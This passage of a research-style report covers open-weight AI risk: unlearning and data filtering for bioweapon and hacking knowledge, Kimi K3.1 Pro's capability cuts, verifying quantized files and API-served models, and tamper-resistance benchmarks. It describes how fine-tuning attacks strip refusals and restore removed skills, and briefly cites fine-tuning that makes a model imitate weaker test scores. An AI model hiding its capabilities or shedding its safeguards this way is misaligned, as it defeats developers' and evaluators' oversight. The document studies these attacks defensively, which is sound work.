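Two of them split the weight matrices into components, each meant to do one job. On a 67-million-parameter model, weak edits left the target facts intact and stronger ones damaged neighboring facts. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, deleting the located components lowered accuracy on film directors from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it damaged other film facts. That was better than deleting random components. RMU lowered accuracy more, by about 70 percentage points, but the team did not check the side effects of a drop that large.

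The most promising result came from a method that finds internal features linked to a concept, such as Harry Potter, and edits the weights that produce them. The edited models resisted retraining better than RMU models did, but so did several models with the same edit applied to randomly chosen features. The resistance may therefore come mostly from the kind of edit rather than the choice of features. It did not come from a general inability to learn, since the edited models could still learn invented facts about as well as the original.

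The fourth experiment reset the rows of weights that represent particular names in the 67-million-parameter model's vocabulary. Recall of the related facts fell to 6%, and copying the rows back from another model raised it to as much as 82%. The rest of the network may have kept the knowledge, but much of what was recovered could have come from the copied rows. When the researchers put the same rows into a model trained without text about those names, its recall rose from 3% to 60%. Few models, in any case, have a separate token for each name. In Qwen3, only one of the 307 names or terms that the team checked did.

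Proud and Fram conclude that removing knowledge from a finished model through unlearning isn't enough to justify releasing its weights. They tested unlearning on harmless facts and one programming language in fairly small models, and many of the results are from exploratory runs. A dangerous capability in a large model may behave differently, particularly if it requires a long chain of steps. They suggest that breaking the links between such steps could be more selective than deleting individual facts, many of which have legitimate uses. They also propose guiding related knowledge into separate, removable weights during training.

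### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving material out of a model's training makes the capability harder to restore. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models differed mainly in whether their training text included certain kinds of biology.

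The target was knowledge related to biological weapons, as measured by WMDP, the multiple-choice test used in several of the unlearning studies above. Its questions are themselves fairly harmless. The team filtered the training text in up to two stages:

1. A language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A simple program then searched all the training documents for these terms. More than 90% contained at most one and stayed in.
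2. A small classifier, trained on documents that experts had labeled, read the remaining documents and decided which ones to remove.

The stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.4% of the main training set and 9.4% of the higher-quality text used at the end. The milder version used the classifier to keep harmless documents in the higher-quality text, so it removed only 5% of that text. Running the classifier took 0.83% of the computing power needed to train a model. Filtering therefore adds little computation for a developer who is about to train a model anyway, but a developer who discovers a dangerous capability in a finished model would also have to train it again.

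Multiple-choice tests can make a filtered model look more knowledgeable than it is. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, well above chance. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test that presented each answer separately and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them. On this test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no overall loss in subjects other than biology, or in common sense and reading comprehension.

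### How well the filtered models resisted further training

The team attacked the models by training them for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, on the same biology documents from which they had drawn the key terms. The filtered models still scored low. O'Brien and colleagues write that other training had undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps, and describe the improvement as more than tenfold.

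In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, which don't teach the biology in question. The filtered models' scores stayed the same. A model trained on the unfiltered text and then treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the internal processing of harmful material, quickly regained its knowledge of the biology. Circuit breaking had therefore only hidden the knowledge, whereas filtering had kept the models from learning most of it.

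The protection is limited against a determined attacker. The attack used 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the amount in each model's original training, and took about 17 hours on two data-center processors. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps of training can usually run several thousand more. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power. Producing the WMDP documents and questions cost more than $200,000, even though they are deliberately harmless substitutes. It is unknown how much an attacker would gain from a smaller or lower-quality collection.

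The models were also limited to text and had no training as chat assistants. Even the unfiltered one answered just over half of the standard WMDP biology questions correctly. The experiment can't show whether larger models would piece together missing knowledge from related subjects.

### What filtering does not prevent

A model that has never read about a subject can still understand a text on it. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when the summary was in the prompt. The same would apply to a filtered model that can search the web, although a person could then find the information without the model.

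Circuit breaking complements filtering because it made the models worse at using the supplied text. Combining the two methods also improved resistance to several other attacks. But when the team fine-tuned the models and also supplied the text, all of the defenses failed.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information. They had an AI model rewrite the biology documents with errors, then added the altered versions to the training text. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and the filtered models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

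Filtering also seems to work poorly against undesirable behavior, as distinct from knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that this sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove. A model doesn't need any particular document to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. Hacking is hard to classify this way because it involves both specific facts about software and a general ability to read and write code, which developers want to keep.

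### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried to limit this ability in a leading open-weight model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model in October 2026 as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. The weights have since appeared on Hugging Face, where the *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page gives the size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Hardly anyone can run a model that large at home, but companies and governments can.

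During the additional training, Moonshot noticed that the model was steadily improving at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarizes the company's explanation that part of the improvement came from security-related text in the general training data and part from security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks. It said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, ChinaTechNews, 2026).

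Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, so it could measure their effect directly. The test asks a model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software and allows three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
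| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open model) | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of unsolved tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still kept 47.7 of the 57.2 percentage points that the version without the cuts had gained over Kimi K3, or about five sixths. Its retention, the share of the uncut version's score that it kept, was 0.90. Proud and Fram set a retention of 0.44 or lower as the standard for a clean removal of Perl, and by that standard these cuts would not count as a removal.

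Two differences from the biology experiment probably explain why filtering achieved so little. Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch. Also, much of what the test requires is ordinary programming skill, which the remaining training continued to improve. Moonshot's data can't separate these explanations. The company has not released its internal test or the version without the cuts, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

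According to Maier, Moonshot argued that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been available for at least three months, and that open models also help defenders check old software that nobody else reviews. Moonshot did not promise that the model can't hack. Its limit is relative to other models, so it rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the published model on simulated company networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026), published on 8 December, reports that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. A lag of about four months fits Moonshot's claim to be behind the best closed models. However, as Martin (2026) points out in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking,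 UK tests find*, Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5 and monitors its use, while anyone can download K3.1 Pro. Only a month earlier, Proud and Fram had written that open-weight models were not yet capable enough to make removing capabilities from the weights critical. AISI's result makes that claim hard to defend for hacking.

AISI did not test whether further training could restore what the cuts had removed, and nobody else appears to have published such a test. Its researchers did not need to restore anything for their own tests, because the unmodified model refused none of their tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. On Moonshot's test, restoration could add at most the 9.5 points that separate the two versions, unless the new training went beyond what the company had left out. The model would mostly be learning the skill for the first time, since the released version never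 trained on the missing material. When a model has such a skill but refuses to use it, developers can modify a copy before release and measure how capable it becomes. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models.

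## Whether the downloaded file matches the model that was tested

AISI ran its hacking tests on Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had published it. Most claims about a model's abilities are less directly about the file people use, because developers usually test the full-precision weights, while people at home download a smaller file, often made by someone else. People apply the scores to that file because it has the same name. Some of these files don't work at all, and others differ from the tested model in ways that can't be seen from the name.

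### One name, many files

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, found 23 rounded versions of one small Qwen model from a single publisher. A version's name can mislead even when it includes the format. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, examined versions of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model whose names suggest 2 or 3 bits per weight but which use 5.4 to 5.9. The model's rows are 896 weights long, which doesn't divide evenly into the format's blocks of 256, so the program uses a 4-bit format for many rows instead.

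A good score on one task doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared Qwen3 14B at 16 bits with a 4-bit version. The 4-bit version did slightly better in math and slightly worse on MMLU, but solved five fewer of 164 programming problems. That difference could be due to chance, and a 4-bit Mistral model scored higher than its original on all three tests. Verma therefore advises testing the exact file on the tasks it will do.

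A score also depends on the test settings and the program running the model. When Verma raised only the maximum length of an answer, from 8 to 1,024 tokens, Qwen3 8B's score on math word problems rose from 0.08% to 93.2%. The lower limit had cut off every answer. Verma also cites a study by Pape and colleagues in which the same weights' scores differed by up to 16.6 percentage points across five programs for running models.

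A statistical guarantee can fail when a model's settings change. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers to each question, with a guarantee that the set will contain the right one, say, 90% of the time. It uses questions with known answers to set a cutoff for which answers to include. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, ran eight small models at 4 bits and a low temperature, a setting that makes likely answers even more likely. With a cutoff set under the same conditions, the set contained the right answer 90% of the time. With cutoffs from other precisions and temperatures, the average was 64% and the worst case was 51%. Temperature probably caused most of the drop, because the largest failures occurred at low temperatures, though coarse rounding made them worse.

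The scores that publishers report can be unreliable too. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) tested the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face for classifying text as positive, negative or neutral. About 60% of the model cards, the pages describing the models, gave no score. Of the models with a score, about 88% did worse in the new tests than their cards reported. The researchers call this overstatement, but their tests don't establish that, because most cards didn't name the test data and the team had to use similar datasets. A model may do worse on unfamiliar text even if its developer reported the original result correctly.

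For 23% of the models, users couldn't tell from the card which output label meant positive and which meant negative. Download counts were only weakly related to accuracy, so users couldn't rely on popularity instead of testing.

### Files that did not work

Patodiya ran all 305 files in Ollama's official library that came from 15 chosen model lines, could write code and were no larger than 8 GB. The audit also covered 22 popular files from Hugging Face. Patodiya first tested each file on 15 easy Python problems. If a file solved no more than two, while higher-precision versions of the same model typically solved at least eight, Patodiya tested it on all 164 HumanEval+ problems.

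Seven of the 305 official files failed. Six of them solved none of the 164 problems, and the other solved six. All seven were 2- or 3-bit versions of models with fewer than 4 billion parameters: four of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, two of Llama 3.2 1B and one of Phi-3.5 mini. They produced text at normal speed. One wrote a fluent introduction, the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, but no working code.

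Patodiya rounded the original weights for five of the seven files again, using the same recipe, to check whether faulty conversion or the rounding itself caused the problem. Every tensor matched the library's version, so the files were intact and the recipe caused the problem. An earlier version of the study had attributed the problem to faulty conversion because it compared the files with another publisher's, which followed a different recipe.

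The library's recipe didn't use an importance matrix, which records how active each input to a weight matrix is while the model processes sample text. This record helps the rounding program keep errors small where they would affect the output most. The table shows how many of the 164 problems Qwen2.5-Coder 3B solved with and without an importance matrix.

| Format | Library file | With an importance matrix |
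|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 0 | 106 to 113 |
| Q3_K_S | 0 | 13 to 30 |
| Q3_K_M | 0 | 76 to 89 |
| Q3_K_L | 0 | 80 to 86 |

The library's 4-bit file solved 132. Patodiya could not explain why the repaired 2-bit file did better than the 3-bit ones. The recipe without an importance matrix also worked for the smaller 1.5B version of the same model, so a publisher has to run each file to know whether it works.

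Two files from Hugging Face failed for a different reason. They lacked the template that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, so the software used a generic one. With the right template, their scores rose from 16 and 18 problems to 98 and 101.

The count of seven is a minimum. It leaves out DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, which scored poorly at every precision, because the audit had no working version to compare it with. At 16 bits, the model solved 16 of the 164 problems (about 10%), while its developers report 65% on an earlier version of the test with their own prompt. The cause may be that its files don't specify how to split text into tokens, but other models without this information worked.

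Patodiya proposes that libraries run the 15 problems on every file before publishing it, which takes about 30 seconds on a gaming graphics card. Where a 16-bit version exists, they could also compare the file's perplexity with that version's. Perplexity was 27 to 5,700 times that of the 16-bit model in the five failed files that Patodiya measured, but only about 5% higher in two 4-bit files. If a file failed, the library would remake it with an importance matrix or withhold it.

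The short test catches only severe failures, and only in Python. None of the 66 files that passed it turned out to be unusable, but one 2-bit file that passed solved only 10 of 49 other problems, while a 4-bit version solved 28. In October 2026, two months after the audit, Ollama's library still offered the five failed files that Patodiya had rebuilt, with no warning on their pages.

### What a signature proves

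Publishers can calculate a hash, which is a short code derived from all of a file's bytes, and sign it digitally. Users can then check that nobody has changed the file since the holder of a particular key signed it. The signature doesn't show what the file was made from. A model's developer may sign the original weights, but someone else usually rounds them, and that person could tamper with the result and still give it a valid signature.

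The obvious check is to round the original weights again and compare the hashes. This works only if two honest attempts produce exactly the same bytes, and on different computers they often don't:

1. For each block of weights, the rounding program tries several step sizes, looking for the one with the smallest total error.
2. To calculate the error, it repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds a third.
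3. Some processors can do both in one instruction and round only the final result. Otherwise, the processor rounds after multiplying and again after adding. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.0088 in one instruction and 0.01 in two.
4. If two step sizes are almost equally good, such a difference can change which one the program chooses.
5. A different step size changes the bytes stored for that block, and therefore the hash of the whole file.

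Liu and Tsai rounded the same Qwen model on a computer with an Apple M4 chip and on one with an x86 processor. Repeating the process on one machine always gave the same file, but the two machines produced different files in three of the four formats. The files matched in the fourth format, which doesn't search for step sizes. The compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the processor, had combined two operations on the Apple machine but not on the other. Turning off this combining made all four formats match and changed the perplexity of the 4-bit version by only 0.06%.

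Publishers rarely provide what such a check requires. Among 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, Liu and Tsai found none that recorded the compiler, the type of processor and this setting. The GGUF format has no field for them. For 148 of the repositories, outsiders could get both the original weights and any importance matrix, so they lacked only the record of how the publisher had made the file.

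Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files of four Qwen models on the x86 machine. They reproduced one using only what the model cards disclosed. They reproduced seven after adding the exact precision of each tensor, which they read from the published files, and using a build that kept the two operations separate. They had to use the publisher's importance matrix. When they recalculated the matrix from the same sample text, its values differed slightly, and 141 of the 335 tensors in the rounded file came out different.

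Accepting files that are merely similar would leave room for tampering. In one experiment, Liu and Tsai changed the weights for a single token by less than the differences they had set out to tolerate. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". They therefore recommend requiring an exact match and having whoever rounds a model sign a list of everything that went into the file:

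- the hash of the original weights
- the precision of each tensor
- the hash of the importance matrix, if there is one
- the version of the rounding program, the compiler, its settings and the type of processor
- the template and the rules for splitting text into tokens

Other people could then remake the file and publish their results in a permanent public log. A match would show that the file came from the stated weights, but not that it works: Patodiya reproduced all five failed files exactly. A match also wouldn't expose a developer who had prepared the original weights to misbehave after rounding, because a copy made honestly from them would misbehave in the same way.

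### Checking a model on someone else's server

People who use a model through an online service can't inspect the file, and the service could save money by running a smaller or more coarsely rounded model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions. The classifiers were right 49 to 52% of the time, no better than guessing, although similar classifiers distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy. Asking the model what it is doesn't help, because models rarely answer correctly about their own size or precision. A dishonest service could also detect common test questions and send only those to the real model.

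Newer tests look for statistical differences across many answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) covers rounded, fine-tuned and replaced models. The difficulty is that honest services also differ, for example in temperature or in hidden instructions. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to allow for this. They run the claimed model themselves and calculate how surprising it would find each answer from the service:

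z = [(s₁ − h₁) + (s₂ − h₂) + …] ÷ √(v₁ + v₂ + …)

For each token, s is the surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives the token. h is the mean surprise under the model's probabilities at that point, and v is the variance. If the claimed model wrote the answer, z should be close to 0. Mei and colleagues first find the temperature that brings the average z of all the answers closest to 0, which corrects for most differences in settings. They then count the answers with z above 3. For 200 long answers from Qwen3.8 27B, they treated more than five such answers as evidence of a substitute, a limit they had set by running the real model with a range of legitimate settings.

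The test wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time across 26 services running Qwen3.8 27B or Gemma 4 31B. When another model wrote a tenth of 200 answers, the test flagged the service at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Collecting the answers cost less than $0.16. Mei and colleagues also adapted two older tests, including the rank-based one, to allow for the same range of settings, but neither detected any of these substitutions on short answers.

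The new test also misses some changes. It almost never detected long answers from the previous Qwen release running on its developer's own platform, even when they made up a quarter of the answers. Services that run 4-bit versions nearly always passed when answers were short. The team had counted some rounded versions as legitimate, so the test is not designed to detect rounding. It usually flagged a service that adds its own instructions to each request, even though the service discloses this.

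### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

A developer can test services more directly because it knows how its model should behave. Moonshot AI began doing so after users complained that its Kimi K2 model was worse at calling software tools on some services than on others. According to its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company sends each service 4,000 requests and measures how well the service agrees with Moonshot's own service about when to call a tool, and what share of the calls have inputs in the required form.

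In November 2025, Moonshot tested 14 other deployments of one K2 version. Two fell below the 80% agreement with its own service that Moonshot considers acceptable. Repeated runs on Moonshot's service agree only about 84% of the time, because the model's answers are partly random. In six other deployments, only 72 to 76% of the calls had the right form, compared with 100% on Moonshot's service.

Such a gap can appear even when the weights are the same. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer describes getting 218 valid tool calls from the published weights in vLLM, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. vLLM had left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of answering. It had also garbled empty messages and rejected calls with slightly unusual labels. Fixes to the template raised the number of valid calls to 1,007.

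Most of the remaining errors occurred because the weights don't include the Enforcer, a component of Moonshot's service that prevents the model from calling tools the user hasn't offered. Without it, the model sometimes called tools from earlier in the conversation. The perfect score therefore depended on both the model and the Enforcer, and someone who downloaded only the weights could not reproduce it. A service could also reach 100% on this measure by adding a similar component to a worse model.

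Moonshot has since extended the verifier to test reading text in images, solving long math problems and programming. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that long answers expose rounding damage and memory errors that short tests miss. The company also gives services early access to new models so they can find such problems before release.

### What two files reveal that one does not

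Anyone with two files of the same model can list the tensors in each and compare their names, sizes, precision and contents. This shows whether one file has a part that the other lacks. Patodiya found 435 tensors in Alibaba's files of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and 434 in Ollama's, because Alibaba had stored the output layer separately. A comparison can also show that apparently different files are the same. Ollama's failed Phi-3.5 file had three copies on Hugging Face under other names, one of which had a different hash but identical tensors. Someone might have mistaken any of these copies for independent confirmation that the model itself was bad.

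Comparing files at different precisions is harder because nearly every rounded tensor will differ, but it still reveals missing parts. For example, users found Gemma 4's prediction heads in Google's phone file.

Users who have only the downloaded file usually can't tell what the developer removed from the model. They can see weights set to zero and the noisy rows in Chameleon's output layer, but a file with deleted layers may look like a smaller model. If the developer trained a skill away, nobody can tell which weights changed without comparing the file to the earlier version.

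### What it would cost to test every file

Developers have good reasons to publish several versions. A phone, a laptop and a data-center processor need different formats, and a user with 8 GB of memory may prefer a somewhat worse model to none.

Moonshot's complete set of checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, so running it on 23 versions of a model that size would take about two weeks. But a library doesn't need the full set to find a file that can't write a single working function. It could run a 30-second test on every file and save the longer tests for the most popular ones. Recording how a file was made takes even less work, because the publisher has that information when making the file.

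### What a usable statement would name

A usable statement about what a model can do would give the file's hash, its precision, the parts of the model it includes, the software and settings used, and the result of a test on that file. For example, Patodiya's audit supports the statement that the Q2_K file of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B in Ollama's library, identified by its hash and made without an importance matrix, solved 0 of 164 HumanEval+ problems. The test used Ollama 0.32.6, always selected the most likely token, and limited each answer to 768 tokens.

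A claim that a model can't do something needs the same detail. "Qwen2.5-Coder 3B can't program at 2 bits" would be false, because another file in the same format solved 113 of those problems. The hash matters because a library can replace a file without changing its name, and the new file then needs its own test. One of the files in Patodiya's audit was replaced this way.

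## Testing what a model can do after others have modified it

Even a careful test of the exact file that people download covers only that file, and anyone can then retrain the model, round its weights or prune it. A claim that an open-weight model can't do something therefore also covers versions that others may make later. Few developers have reported testing modified versions of their models before release.

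### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A score depends on the method behind it, which includes the wording of the request, the tools, the number of attempts and any further training. Whatever method the developer chooses,

score with the tested method ≤ highest score with any method

If a model solves 40% of a set of problems with one method, 40% is a lower bound on its capability, and a better method can only raise it. A score of zero gives a lower bound of zero, which rules nothing out. Showing that a model cannot do a task requires an upper bound, and finding one would mean trying every method.

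The number of attempts alone can change a test's result. A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a task will probably fail a single trial, but in 100 independent attempts its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. After 300 failures in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, but only for the model file, request and settings tested.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which the method of drawing out a skill affected results on certain tasks much more than the version of the model did. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning can make a model imitate a weaker model's scores, and adds that the grader can also limit what a test shows. A grader that can't perceive the difference between two answers has to give both the same mark.

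### What a failed attempt at restoration shows

Training a model on the missing skill is a stronger test than just prompting the model to use it. If the skill doesn't return, the test shows only that this training didn't restore it, since a longer run might.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six methods meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. Researchers who propose such methods usually report how well the refusals survive a fixed amount of training. The team applied each method to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then trained each protected model to comply, on three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. They did this at three learning rates, which set the size of the training steps, for a total of 72 runs. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully, specifically and convincingly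 a model complies.

In all 72 runs, the score was higher at the end than at release, by 0.37 on average. At the highest learning rate, the six protected versions of Llama 3.1 8B had final scores within 0.013 of the unprotected version's. But one protection method kept the score low on one model throughout, and in several other runs the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability.

An attack's success can depend on details other than its length. Zloczower and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues, who overturned claims about two protection methods by changing details such as the random seed or the training program. One was RepNoise, which Proud and Fram later used in their Perl experiments. To check whether an attack was long enough, testers can double the amount of training and see whether the score still rises. A curve that has leveled off is better evidence than a single score,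 but not proof, because progress may be slow at first and speed up later.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that simulated attacks give tighter upper bounds on a model's worst behavior. Strictly speaking, such attacks raise the lower bound, and their results can serve as an upper estimate only for attackers with no more money, data and skill than the testers.

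### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In a study published in August 2025, OpenAI tried to simulate an attacker modifying gpt-oss, its first open-weight model family in years. Before releasing the models, it fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It assumed the attacker had expert staff, could collect specialized data and had a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch.

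The team trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the same software that OpenAI used for its own reasoning models. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, the team also trained the model to answer specialist questions and use a web browser. For hacking, the team trained it on 264 competition puzzles.

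OpenAI compared the results with its closed model o3, which it had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology comparison also included three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but the hacking comparison used only o3.

Fine-tuning raised several of the biology scores substantially. On one test with long written answers, the release version scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version did better than the human experts. A developer who tested only the release version would have found no capability on that test. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of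 a version of DeepSeek R1 that could search the web.

In hacking, the training made little difference. The model had not refused these tasks before the training, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. All versions scored below o3, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. Other methods, such as having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points.

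OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. It says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

OpenAI acknowledges that the study did not reach a true upper bound. The training sets were small and the tools simple, and the team did not add the harmful documents it had filtered out back to the training data. OpenAI suspects that more biology text would not have helped much. It had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. But halving the material is a much weaker measure than removing it, which made a clear difference in *Deep Ignorance*.

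OpenAI also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens the case for releasing it. Finally, the team tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, not the published file, although OpenAI says the two have similar capabilities.

### How many developers report such tests

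gpt-oss was an exception. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, examined the documentation of ten model families from 2025, taking the most downloaded one from each of ten organizations. As of October 2025, only OpenAI had reported tests on modified versions. Six of the ten organizations at least briefly mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned training a model to resist tampering. The developers of the image and video generators that the team examined didn't report tests on modified versions either. Some developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

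Casper and colleagues argue that a full assessment has to cover every kind of modification an outsider might use. Besides fine-tuning, they list steering (shifting a model's internal values while it runs), editing weights directly, pruning, quantization, distillation, merging the model with another, and inserting hidden behavior that a trigger sets off. Researchers studying resistance to tampering have mostly looked at fine-tuning.

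Many people use pruning and quantization, unlike the other modifications, only to make a model fit on their device. A developer who tests only the intact 16-bit model would miss the refusals lost through pruning and the unlearned text that quantization brings back.

At least one more developer, Thinking Machines Lab, has since reported tests on modified versions of a model. It released Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes versions with suppressed refusals, which the company used to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company also mentions a fine-tuning study of worst-case capabilities and early tests by four outside organizations. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

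### TamperBench

Such results are hard to compare when every team chooses its own attacks, settings and scores. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, offer a common procedure. The University of Waterloo and the research group FAR.AI led the project, and the software is public. For each model and attack, it works as follows:

1. The program runs one of nine attacks. Eight are forms of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth alters the model's internal values while it runs.
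2. It tries 40 combinations of settings, such as different learning rates.
3. It scores each modified version on harmful requests with StrongREJECT, and on general ability with 560 questions from a test called MMLU-Pro.
4. It rejects any version whose MMLU-Pro score has fallen by more than 10% of its original value, and reports the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest.

The limit in the last step excludes models that comply but are too damaged to be useful. When no limit was applied, the version of Qwen3 8B with the highest StrongREJECT score answered 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 59% for the original.

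The team tested 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering or misuse. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74 while largely preserving general ability. Larger models were no safer, and in a smaller set of tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.93. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, though much less.

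One of the five protected versions, made with a method called TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But even before any attack, it answered only about 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven protection methods to three models, but none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

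A protection method can look strong if developers test it only against a weak attack. Against an attack limited to 64 training steps, with only 2% of the training data harmful, a method called Booster reduced Qwen3 8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, the score was at least 0.82 even with Booster.

TamperBench has so far measured whether a model complies with specific and convincing answers, not whether those answers would work. The experiments also did not include models whose training data was filtered to keep out dangerous knowledge, and the nine attacks do not include pruning or quantization.

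### The worst case or the added risk

Casper and colleagues consider it necessary to test modified versions of an open-weight model because outsiders can change the model cheaply and nobody can recall it. When OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, it could return to an earlier version on its own servers. It could not have done this with gpt-oss, whose weights are public. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) also calls for such tests before developers release open weights. It recommends that developers list the methods they tried and publish the results as a lower bound on what modified versions can do.

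Others judge a model by how much risk it adds beyond models that are already public. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents little harm. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) applies this reasoning to a programming model with 32 billion parameters. Meta compared it with three open-weight models, including gpt-oss, found its hacking and biology skills broadly comparable or weaker, and therefore published the weights.

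Meta plans to explore tests of harmful fine-tuning in future, but it did not run any because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is doubtful because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish a version for ordinary users to download. Meta's comparison of models is also valid only if fine-tuning would improve them all by about the same amount, which its tests can't show.

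Judging each release against the previous best can also let risk build up. If every new model may score 3 points higher than the best one already public, ten releases can raise the level by 30 points, though no single release stands out. OpenAI gives a similar warning in its study and recommends also considering the absolute level of risk. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend regularly.

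Supporters of open weights also argue that openness allows independent checking. Hossain and colleagues could run these attacks because they had the weights. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, calls open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability" despite the results. Outsiders can examine such a model's internal workings and check its developer's claims, and defenders can adapt it to find flaws in their own systems. However, most outsiders can start only after release, when their findings can improve the next model but can't stop the current one from spreading.

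Thorough testing is expensive, and few developers could match the budget OpenAI assumed. But Casper and colleagues note that some attacks may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Developers can run these attacks for the same price, so cost is a poor reason not to test them.

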